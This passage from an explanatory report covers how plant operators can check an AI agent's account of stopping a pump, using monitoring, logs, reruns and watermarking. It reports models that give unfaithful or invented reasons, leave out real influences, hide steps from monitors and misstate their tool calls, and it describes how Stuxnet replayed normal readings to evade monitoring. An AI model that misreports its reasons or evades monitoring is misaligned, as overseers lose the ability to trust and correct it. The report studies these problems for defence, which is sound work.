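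A report of an injected thought was therefore good evidence of an injection, but a denial was only weak evidence against one. If the chance of an injection was initially 50%, and we count every failure as a denial, a denial lowers that chance only to about 44%.

In another experiment in the study, the model showed some access to its internal states but also invented a reason in the same exchange. The researchers forced an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model replied that the word was an accident. When the researchers had also injected the pattern for "bread" into its earlier activations, the model more often replied that the word was intentional, so its answer depended on a record of what it had been about to say. It then made up a reason for using the word.

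Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection test with large open-source models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. The models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they could not reliably identify what it was. An agent with that ability might correctly report that something was odd about its decision to stop pump B but name the wrong cause.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a model's internal activity that it can put into words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of activations makes that word more likely to appear, now or later, averaged over a thousand texts. They could then see which words a model was disposed to produce, or swap one pattern for another. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport,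 the pattern for "soccer" was active, and the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

These patterns make up a small part of what the model represents. When the researchers split a concept's representation in two, the reportable part accounted for 6% to 7% of its variation. When they swapped that part for another concept's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

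Their experiment with languages bears most directly on stated reasons. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French, but when asked to continue it, wrote in fluent Spanish. The same change altered the model's report but not its behaviour, with similar results across eight passages.

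The model's reports and behaviour drew on the same internal patterns when questions required combining facts. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to think of a spider without naming it. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic reports in its own summary that a model prevented from using these patterns still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities.

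So a model may report what it worked out deliberately more reliably than what it did as routine. Switching pumps at low pressure could well be routine for an agent that has done it many times, though nobody seems to have tested such an agent. The evidence also comes from artificial interference. Without the swap, the model named the language correctly, so the experiment cannot show how often reports and behaviour differ in normal use. The method also works mainly for concepts that a single word can express, unlike "suction pressure below its limit while a changeover is due".

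### Reasoning that the model needs

Young cites Baker and colleagues for the view that a model's written reasoning can be highly informative for monitoring even when it is not strictly faithful to the model's computation. The argument is strongest for hard tasks, because a model that cannot carry out every step internally has to write some of them down and use them, and a reader can see those steps.

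A model can work through several steps without writing them down. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and it answered 49 without writing any working. The intermediate results, 21 and 42, appeared in turn in its activations. The decision at 03:12 was easier, since the agent only had to compare one pressure with one limit. The agent probably didn't need any reasoning it wrote before stopping pump B, and unneeded reasoning is the least informative kind about why it acted.

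The same agent might have to work out which of 40 alarms came first and which of the others followed from it. It would be much less likely to manage this without writing notes, so an investigator could learn more from them. The three-dots test could show whether the agent had needed the notes.

What the reasoning contains is also better evidence than what it omits. If the agent wrote "changeover due tonight anyway" before stopping the pump, the supervisor has good reason to check whether the schedule influenced the decision. The schedule may still have mattered if the agent didn't mention it. An omission is stronger evidence for some types of influence than for others. In a study of logic puzzles that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A changeover schedule is presumably a helpful hint, so its absence from the reasoning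 would be weak evidence that it had no influence.

Even when a model needs its written working to reach an answer, that working may be hard to read, since Roger and Greenblatt, also cited by Young, showed that models can hide steps in ordinary-looking text. A plant also cannot count on newer models being easier to follow. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

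### Training models to explain themselves

Some recent work tries to improve explanations by checking them against behaviour. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit an input so that their own decision should change. For the pump agent, the edit might set suction pressure to its normal value, which should lead the agent to leave pump B running. The researchers could then check whether each edit changed the decision.

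Larger models produced more edits that worked. Young found that size had almost no effect on a different measure, whether a model mentioned a planted hint. More troubling, when a prompt guided the models through a rationale first, their edits became smaller and closer to the evidence that people would have picked out, but worked less often. An operator who judged these explanations by how sensible they looked would have preferred the less faithful ones.

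*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models on the measured results of such experiments, then showed each model a transcript in which it had received a hint and asked whether its answer would change without the hint. The trained models predicted this substantially better than the original model. Their training examples came from other kinds of experiment, so the skill carried over to some extent. This is encouraging, but a model can learn to predict its own behaviour from patterns in past cases, as an outsider could, without any access to what happened inside it on a given occasion.

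A software update could make a model's learned explanations out of date. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) tests for this by training a model to explain the behaviour of its original version. The training also shifts the model's own behaviour somewhat, so the researchers can compare its explanations with both the old behaviour and the new. If the explanations fit the new behaviour better, the model is doing more than repeating what it learned. The paper reports that explanations do track the change. A plant would need that property in an agent whose maker updates it every few months.

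None of this measures whether an explanation helps the person who reads it, but *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a way to do so. People predict a model's answer to a follow-up question, first without its explanation of an earlier answer and then with it. The explanation's value is the change in their accuracy, which can be negative if the explanation misleads them. The supervisor faces the same task when deciding about pump C.

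### The reason given for stopping pump B

The agent's statement that it stopped pump B because of low pressure is best treated as a hypothesis. The actual reason may be something else in its input, such as the changeover schedule, the note in the shift log, or the record of what it did last time. An engineer can test each of these by removing it from the input and rerunning the decision to see whether the agent still stops the pump.

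Until someone does that, the hint experiments give a very rough idea of how much to trust the stated reason. Suppose the pressure was low, and the supervisor thinks the pressure and the schedule are equally likely to have made the agent act. The agent's account mentions only the pressure. Assume that the agent would never mention the schedule if the schedule played no part, and that if the schedule did play a part, the agent would leave it out as often as Young's models left out their hints.

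| What the supervisor reads | How often it omits the real influence | Chance that the schedule was the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning of the most open model | 10% | 9% |
| Reasoning, all models together | 30% | 23% |
| Reasoning of the least open model | 60% | 38% |
| Final answer only, average model | 71% | 42% |

If the supervisor has only the final message, they should lower their estimate from 50% to about 42%. A plant agent may be far more or less open about its reasons than models answering quiz questions, so the table is useful mainly for the size of the differences. Which model it is and whether anyone can see its reasoning both matter a good deal.

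Asking the agent again is a weak check. The second answer comes from the same system, and if the first is still in its input, it can influence the second. In Young's experiment, telling a model what it had supposedly answered before changed some of its answers.

An engineer could ask a fresh copy of the model the same question, giving it the readings and commands but not the first message. A different explanation would be a reason for doubt. Agreement would be weak evidence that the stated reason was the actual one, because anyone who saw low pressure followed by a stopped pump would suggest the same reason, including a model that had never controlled the pump.

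A rule-based controller is different because its reason exists outside its message, in a rule that an engineer can read and rerun. A language model can have some of this advantage. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which the model translates a question into a short program, and ordinary software runs the program to get the answer. People can then inspect how the program produces the answer, though the method does not extend to open-ended problems that can't be translated into code. If the pump agent worked this way, the supervisor could read the rule that stopped pump B, but would still not know why the model wrote that rule or whether it would write the same one for pump C.

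## Design features that let an operator check the account

A supervisor can check the 03:12 message only against evidence that someone had already arranged to collect. Engineers have used some of the necessary equipment for decades, but methods for testing the reasons an AI agent gives are recent and mostly untried.

### Sensing the equipment itself

A status light can show the equipment's actual position instead of the command sent to it. Circuit breakers have small auxiliary contacts that move with the main ones. Engineers often connect two of them, one that closes when the breaker closes and one that closes when it opens. In a working breaker exactly one of the pair is closed, so if both are open or both are closed, the display can show the position as unknown. With only one contact, a broken wire could look the same as an open breaker.

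Such sensors test claims about state, but each covers only one part of the equipment.

| Measurement on pump C | What it shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Breaker closed | The motor has a power supply | The motor may not be turning |
| Motor current | The motor is drawing power | The shaft may have jammed, or the coupling to the pump may have broken |
| Pump shaft speed | The pump is turning | The pump may be full of vapour |
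| Flow leaving the pump | The pump is moving water | The water may be returning to the tank through a bypass |
| Flow into the boiler | The boiler is getting water | The flow meter may be faulty |

The size of the motor current can also indicate a fault. A jammed pump makes the motor draw several times its normal current, while a broken coupling makes it draw much less than normal.

The evidence for direct sensing comes mostly from accidents such as Three Mile Island, where the valve light showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's actual position. Direct sensors also fail. A position switch can slip on its bracket and show a half-open valve as shut, so it helps to have a second measurement that works on a different principle, such as the temperature of the pipe downstream.

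### Instruments on a separate path

To test the claim about suction pressure, the operator needs a second measurement of that pressure. A second gauge is fully separate from the first only if it has its own connection to the pipe, sensing element, power supply and cable, and if its reading reaches the operator without passing through the supervisory software. Ideally, a different technician calibrates it against a different reference. The gauge also needs its own record of the pressure at 03:12.

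Such a gauge can nearly settle whether the system's sensor failed, as the earlier probability calculation showed. But when two instruments disagree, the operator can't tell from their readings alone which is wrong. Many protective systems therefore use three and act on the middle value. If the three read 4.1, 6.4 and 6.5 bar, the system uses 6.4, so the one low reading cannot stop the pump. This fails if two of the three instruments share a pipe and it becomes blocked.

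### Event order and clocks

A sequence-of-events recorder connects to each important breaker, relay and alarm, and often records times to the nearest millisecond. An operator can use these times to check the system's claims about its actions, because a command cannot have caused something that happened before it. At Salem, computer data of this kind contained evidence of the breaker failure.

Operators can compare times from two recorders only if the clocks agree. Plants often distribute the time from a common source, such as a satellite receiver. If one clock may be wrong by up to ε₁ and the other by up to ε₂, the order of two events is certain only when

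|t₁ − t₂| > ε₁ + ε₂

Suppose a log shows a stop command to pump B at 03:12:04.210, and the events recorder shows the breaker opening 58 milliseconds later, at 03:12:04.268. If both clocks are accurate to within a millisecond, the command came first. If the command log uses an ordinary computer clock that could be wrong by 100 milliseconds, the breaker may have opened before the command, perhaps because a protective relay tripped it.

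The time between a command and a breaker's opening is also evidence of whether the command caused it. If the breaker has never taken less than 40 milliseconds to open in tests, a command sent 10 milliseconds before it opened probably was not the cause.

Recorders' logs can also contain errors. Some recorders read their inputs in turn, so two changes within one cycle can appear in the wrong order. Contacts can bounce as they close and produce several entries for one event. Engineers can check for clock errors by sending the same test pulse to every recorder and comparing the times they record.

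### Command logs that the system does not write

The software that carries out an agent's tool calls, called a harness, usually also writes the log, so the log is independent of the language model but not of the harness. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent.

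A harness can leave things out of its log without anyone intending it. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected them and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that it had dropped replies, for this or one other reason, in 19 of 28 runs with one model, though each log looked complete.

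The researchers found these gaps by keeping a second record outside the harness, collected at two points that the harness could not avoid. One part logged the messages between the harness and the model, and the other logged the programs that ran and the files that changed. Software then compared this record with the harness's log. The log had omitted anything that appeared only in the outside record, and the harness had invented or altered anything that appeared only in the log.

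In the strictest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before the runs, then changed one item in each of 66 logs. The comparison found 64 of the changes. On 84 unaltered logs, the check for invented entries raised no false alarms, and the check for omissions correctly flagged 15 logs from which SWE-agent had dropped something. In an earlier test, the comparison found 109 of 115 changes but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs until the researchers exempted more kinds of entry. Reading the log alone was much less effective. In a similar set of logs, the best of three AI models noticed about half of the changes, and a panel of people noticed about a third.

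An outside record can still contain false information if that information was already false when it was recorded. In another experiment, a modified harness changed a failed software test result to a pass before showing it to the model, so the message log also showed a pass. The log of programs showed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred, because it had stored the code that each program returns to indicate success or failure.

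A plant could use the same arrangement. A gateway between the agent and the motor controls would log every command, and the breaker contacts would show what happened next. The log has to include the details of each command so that they can be compared with the agent's account. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes an agent that reported searching a cloud region in Montreal when its tool call had named Ashburn. A log that recorded only "pump stop requested" could not show that an agent had named the wrong pump in its account.

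According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an auditor can check a claim against such records only if the claim specifies the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "The agent follows the pump procedure" is too vague, but with the gateway's log for October, an auditor could check whether every stop command the agent sent to a feedwater pump that month followed version 3 of the procedure.

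One command that broke the procedure would contradict a system's claim that all its pump commands followed it, even if many other records were missing. Supporting the claim is much harder, because someone has to show that no command could have reached a pump without leaving a record. If a necessary record is missing, Zhao and colleagues would have the auditor report that the claim is undecidable and name the missing record. They prove these points for a simplified model in which outside records are always accurate, and they have not tested the method on a working agent.

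### What a hash chain can prove

Software engineers often protect a log with a hash chain. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find a second text with the same fingerprint. The software calculates a fingerprint hᵢ for each log entry eᵢ from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

The sign ‖ joins the two texts end to end, and the chain begins from an agreed value, h₀.

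Suppose the first entry in a log records a pressure of 4.1 bar, the second a command to stop pump B, and the third a command to start pump C. Each entry has a fingerprint (h₁, h₂ and h₃) calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint, if there is one. If somebody later changes 4.1 to 6.4, an auditor who recalculates the fingerprints will get a different h₃ from the original. But a person who can change the entry may also be able to replace every fingerprint, so somebody outside the system has to keep a copy of the original h₃.

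A hash chain does not reveal that an entry was false when the software wrote it, because the software computes the hash from the false entry and the chain still verifies. The chain also does not show that the software failed to write an entry at all. Dai and colleagues made a harness omit a reply from the log in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in 14 others. All 28 logs passed the hash-chain check, but comparing them with an outside record revealed the error in each.

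### Comparing readings with a model of the plant

An operator can also test an observation by calculating what an instrument should read. The difference is called a residual:

r = y − ŷ

The residual is y − ŷ, where y is the measured value and ŷ is the value a model predicts from other measurements. Suppose the tank above the feedwater pumps is at 5.0 bar. The water's height adds 1.8 bar and pipe friction takes away 0.3 bar, so the model predicts a suction pressure of 6.5 bar. If the sensor reads 4.1 bar, the residual is −2.4 bar.

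Engineers have to choose how large a residual should raise an alarm. If ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 bar and the alarm limit is 0.3 bar either way, a healthy sensor will raise a false alarm on about 0.27% of readings, or about 230 times a day at one reading a second. Waiting for several large residuals in a row reduces false alarms but delays real ones.

A large residual shows that the reading differs from the model's prediction, but either could be wrong. For instance, the model assumes a clear pipe, so its prediction would be too high if a blocked strainer lowered the real pressure. Comparing several residuals can narrow down the cause.

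| Fault | System's sensor minus prediction | Separate gauge minus prediction | System's sensor minus separate gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's sensor reads low | Low | Normal | Low |
| The separate gauge reads low | Normal | Low | High |
| A strainer has blocked | Low | Low | Normal |
| The tank level reads too high | Low | Low | Normal |

The last two faults produce the same pattern, so these residuals cannot distinguish between them.

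Physics-based diagnostic programs diagnose faults from patterns like these. In the Argonne project described earlier, a language model puts the findings of one such program, PRO-AID, into words. The model's wording could make a diagnosis sound more certain than it is. For example, if PRO-AID has narrowed the fault to the strainer or the tank level, the sentence might mention only the strainer. A safer design would print the program's full list of possible faults beside the sentence and block any sentence that did not match the list. The test that Enlit World reported does not show how often the wording differs from the diagnosis.

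### Stuxnet and the replay of normal readings

A residual check assumes that the readings show the plant's current state. Stuxnet, malware written to damage uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, could make that assumption false. The centrifuges were fragile, so a protection system isolated any that failed and vented the gas when pressure rose too far. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) reconstructed from the code how an early version of Stuxnet attacked this system.

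The malicious code sat inside the controllers, between the sensors and the legitimate program. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values, then played them to the legitimate program in a loop. The control-room screens and software alarms received the same values. Meanwhile, the code closed valves so that gas could enter the centrifuges but not leave, and the pressure rose. The legitimate program kept running, but its commands had no effect.

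More sensors might not have exposed the attack. Langner suspects that the code also changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that the separate pressure controllers would treat any pressure as normal. The plant's other pressure sensors used the same products and logic, so the attackers could corrupt them in the same way. A mechanical gauge with no digital calibration would have given better evidence.

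Langner found that only the early version of Stuxnet replayed readings, although the usual story, repeated in an article in Communications of the ACM, is that the replay left operators "oblivious". A later version changed the speed of the centrifuges and suspended the legitimate program, so any screen that took its values from the controller would have kept showing the speeds from before the attack. Staff in the hall could probably have heard the machines slow from 63,000 revolutions per minute to 120 if they had taken off their ear protection. Nobody has established how many controllers Stuxnet infected, so the code is better evidence of what Stuxnet could hide than of what operators actually saw.

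Recorded readings from a steady plant look normal and agree with one another, so a residual check may accept them. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) reaches this conclusion for nonlinear plants. In *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues show more generally that passive checks can fail against an attacker who knows the model of the plant and has access to some of its signals.

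### Physical watermarking

In 2009, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a countermeasure now called physical watermarking. The controller adds a small, secret random signal to its command and checks that the measurements respond to it. This can expose a recording played back in place of live readings, because the recording reflects only an old signal.

For a plant with one measurement, y, and one command, u, let m be the watermark and d the random disturbances. A simple model is:

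yₜ₊₁ = a·yₜ + b·(uₜ + mₜ) + dₜ

The number a is how much of the present value carries over to the next moment, and b is how strongly the command affects it. The residual subtracts everything that the controller can predict, including the effect of its own watermark:

rₜ₊₁ = yₜ₊₁ − a·yₜ − b·(uₜ + mₜ)

*On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) uses the same residual for plants with many measurements. With live readings, the residual is just the disturbance, which is unrelated to the watermark. A replayed reading contains the effect of an old watermark, but the formula subtracts the effect of the current one, which leaves the term −b·mₜ in the residual.

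The detector multiplies each residual by the watermark that preceded it and averages the results. If σ² is the variance of the watermark, the average should be:

- about 0 with live readings
- about −b·σ² with replayed readings

Suppose b is 0.5, and the watermark and the disturbances both have a standard deviation of 1. A detector that raises an alarm when the average of 100 products falls below −0.25 will raise a false alarm about 0.6% of the time and catch about 97% of replays. This calculation leaves out the noise that would come from differences between the controller's ordinary commands during the recording and during the replay.

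Many researchers use a χ² (chi-square) detector instead of a correlation detector. It adds up the squared residuals and raises an alarm when the total is too large. In simulations for *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* (2017), a sensor fault set off the χ² detector but not the correlation detector, because the faulty readings still responded to the watermark. Using both could help an operator tell a fault from a replay.

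The same result shows why watermarking would not establish whether the pressure claim at 03:12 was correct. If a sensor reads 2.4 bar too low, its readings still rise and fall with the real pressure. The watermark could show that the reading was live, not replayed or frozen, but could not show that it was accurate.

Watermarking also makes control worse, because the random signal disturbs the process. Control engineers often measure this with a score that combines squared deviations from the target and the effort of correcting them, where lower is better. *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016) reports that the score rises linearly with the strength of the watermark, and simulates a watermark that raises the lowest achievable score by 40%. The 2017 simulations used increases from 15% to 95%. The researchers chose these figures for simulation, so the figures do not show what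 a boiler would need.

In the example above, halving the size of the watermark would quarter the loss in control performance it causes, but the detector would need about four times as many readings. CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*, the abstract of a talk on the original work, describes this trade-off between control performance and the delay before detection. *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli, 2014) looks for the watermark that gives the best chance of detection for a given loss in performance. In a boiler, the loss would probably appear as a less steady water level and more wear on the valves.

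The watermark has to stay secret, but malicious code inside the controller, as at Natanz, could read it and calculate a convincing response if the attackers had a good enough model of the plant. It would therefore be better to generate and check the watermark on separate equipment. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) argues that, under certain conditions, the method can limit undetected distortion even when every sensor is malicious. Most of the evidence in this literature comes from mathematics and simulation.

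The system's response to an alarm also has to be decided in advance. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) applies the method to machines that steer by camera. If the evidence of an attack persists, a supervisory program switches to a controller that brings the machine to a damped stop. A boiler still needs water when its readings become suspect, so a plant would have to choose a different response, such as reducing the firing rate.

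### Rerunning the decision

None of these instruments can test the system's reason for stopping pump B. Vispute and Kadam give the example of an agent that makes identical tool calls to check the same database component in two investigations. It checks the component in one because it is working through every layer of the system in order, and in the other because an error message pointed to it.

An engineer can test the agent's stated reason for an action by rerunning the agent on its recorded inputs with some of them changed. This requires the exact version of the model, its instructions and settings, and every reading and message it had received. The rerun must also have no connection to the real pumps, so software returns stored responses to the agent's tool calls. Vispute and Kadam call this mock replay. If the agent requests a reading that nobody recorded, the engineer has to supply one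 from a simulator or end the run.

The engineer should first rerun the agent many times on unchanged inputs, because a language model may make different decisions on the same inputs. If the agent stops pump B in only 30 of 50 unchanged reruns, and then leaves it running in a single rerun with altered inputs, that result is very weak evidence that the alteration changed the decision.

If a changeover was also due at 03:12, the engineer has to alter the two inputs together as well as separately. Suppose the results were:

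| Pressure in the recorded inputs | Changeover due | Reruns in which the agent stops pump B |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | 49 of 50 |
| Low | No | 47 of 50 |
| Normal | Yes | 46 of 50 |
| Normal | No | 1 of 50 |

The fourth row shows that either the pressure or the schedule was enough on its own, but it doesn't show which one the agent acted on that night. The first three rows alone would suggest that neither mattered.

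The altered inputs need to be physically consistent with each other. If the engineer sets the pressure to normal but leaves a low-pressure alarm among the agent's messages, the agent may react to the contradiction. Any input that depends on the pressure has to change with it, and a simulator can help calculate those values.

If the supplier has replaced the model that stopped pump B, a rerun will test the new version instead. A plant could keep its own copy of an open-weight model or require the supplier to preserve old versions. Even an identical copy may not repeat every decision, because small differences in the order in which computers do arithmetic can change a close decision.

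The hint experiments support this method, since they also changed inputs and found influences that were missing from the models' explanations. But they used quiz questions, and it is much easier to change one part of a quiz question without changing anything else than to do the same with the readings of a working plant.

### Testing advice in a simulator

An operator can use a simulator to check an AI system's advice before anyone acts on it. Suppose two identical power lines carry 300 megawatts each into a city, and each can safely carry 500. The system recommends taking one out of service. The simulator removes that line, recalculates the flows and shows 600 megawatts on the other, so the operator rejects the advice. In a real grid, where power divides among many lines, the simulator would repeat the calculation for the loss of each remaining line.

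A simulator tests a prediction about what an action will do, which was Wiener's third question, but not whether the system's account of an earlier action is true. It can also give a wrong answer if it starts from bad data. If the simulator and the AI system both have an open breaker recorded as closed, the simulator may show an unsafe action as safe.

Grid operators have little evidence so far on how well this works with AI advice. The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services plan to test AI tools for grid operators in the laboratory's own operations centre, according to the science news site AZoM, which gives no results yet. The tools combine machine learning with knowledge of physics, partly to reduce the errors that language models make.

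### Displays that link claims to evidence

A display could split the 03:12 message into its claims and show the evidence beside each one, so that an operator can check a claim without searching five systems.

| Claim | Evidence | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system stopped pump B | Stop command, then breaker opening | Gateway and events recorder | Supported |
| Pump C is running | Motor current and flow into the boiler | Separate instruments | Supported |
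| Suction pressure was below its limit | Reading of 4.1 bar | The system's own sensor | No independent evidence |
| The low pressure was the reason | None | None | Untested |

Ordinary software should assign the sources and statuses by fixed rules. In the browser-agent experiments, green ticks based on the agent's own reasoning seem to have made people more confident in wrong answers. AI readers would be a poor substitute for the rules. When Dai and colleagues asked three models how much of their evidence rested on something other than the agent's own words, the models overestimated the share by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points.

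Adding more records to the screen may not help either. Giving those models the outside record made almost no difference to how often they identified the fault in a run. The researchers did not ask the models to use that record to look for altered entries. Still, the results favour a display that shows the operator any mismatch over one that leaves the operator to find it.

A link can also mislead, for example if it opens a test from before a repair, so each link should show the time and the equipment that the record covers. Operators might stop noticing an "untested" label if it always appears beside every reason. The display could make the label prominent only when a decision depends on the reason, such as whether to return the pumps to automatic control.

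### Checking the pump changeover

The figures in this example are invented. At 03:14 the supervisor starts reducing the boiler's firing, which helps whatever the cause, and sends an operator to the separate pressure gauge.

The gateway keeps a command log outside the agent. It recorded that the agent sent a stop command to pump B at 03:12:04.210 and a start command to pump C at 03:12:04.900.

The breaker positions, motor currents and boiler flow show that the system's claims about the state of both pumps are correct. Pump B's breaker is open and its motor draws no current. Pump C's breaker is closed, and its motor current jumped when it started and then settled near its usual value. The flow into the boiler has recovered.

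A second pressure gauge let the operator check the agent's recorded input of 4.1 bar, which was below the limit of 4.5. At 03:24 the operator reported that this separate gauge had recorded 6.4 bar at 03:12 and now read 6.5, while the system's sensor still read 4.1. The plant model predicted 6.5, so the differences between the readings and the prediction also point to a fault in the system's sensor. The water pressure was almost certainly normal, and the message was wrong about it.

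Pump B's breaker opened 58 milliseconds after the stop command, both clocks are accurate to within a millisecond, and no protective relay operated beforehand, so the agent did stop the pump. It stopped pump B before starting pump C, whereas the plant's procedure for a routine changeover starts the standby pump first. This order fits an urgent response to low pressure better than a routine change, although the agent might simply have ignored the procedure.

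The supervisor must decide what the agent may do for the rest of the night before anyone has tested the reason it gave. The agent could do the same to pump C if it acted on the false reading, and nobody knows what it will do if it acted for some other reason. In either case, the supervisor has grounds to withdraw its authority to start and stop feedwater pumps. An operator takes over that job, the pumps' protective relays stay in service, and pump B returns to standby after an inspection. The supervisor can then raise the firing again.

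The next day, an engineer reruns the decision on a copy of the agent. The copy stops pump B in 48 of 50 runs with unchanged inputs, but in only one of 50 with the pressure and everything that depends on it set to normal. No changeover was due that week, so the low reading was very probably the reason for the stop. The agent therefore described its reason correctly, except that it mistook a faulty reading for a real fall in pressure.

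The plant withholds automatic pump control until a technician has replaced the sensor and engineers have changed the control software so that the agent cannot stop a pump because of a single low reading. The engineers test the change in a simulator before restoring automatic control.

| Finding | Decision on automatic pump control |
|---|---|
| Both instruments showed low pressure, and the reruns depend on it | Restore it after fixing whatever lowered the pressure |
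| The breaker opened before the stop command | Withhold it until engineers know why the relay tripped and why the agent claimed the action |
| The agent also stops the pump at normal pressure | Withhold it until engineers find what else makes it act |
| A pump started or stopped with no command in the gateway's log and no relay trip | Withhold it until they find how a command bypassed the gateway |

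Some things remain unverified. The reruns show what the agent tends to do, but not what happened inside it at 03:12. With one stop in 50 reruns at normal pressure, the true rate could still be about one in ten. The separate gauge and the tank instruments could share a calibration error, which a technician can rule out only by testing them against another reference. The gateway's log does not prove that every command has to pass through the gateway. Nobody has tested how the agent would respond to a false reading from a different sensor, such as the one for the boiler's water level.
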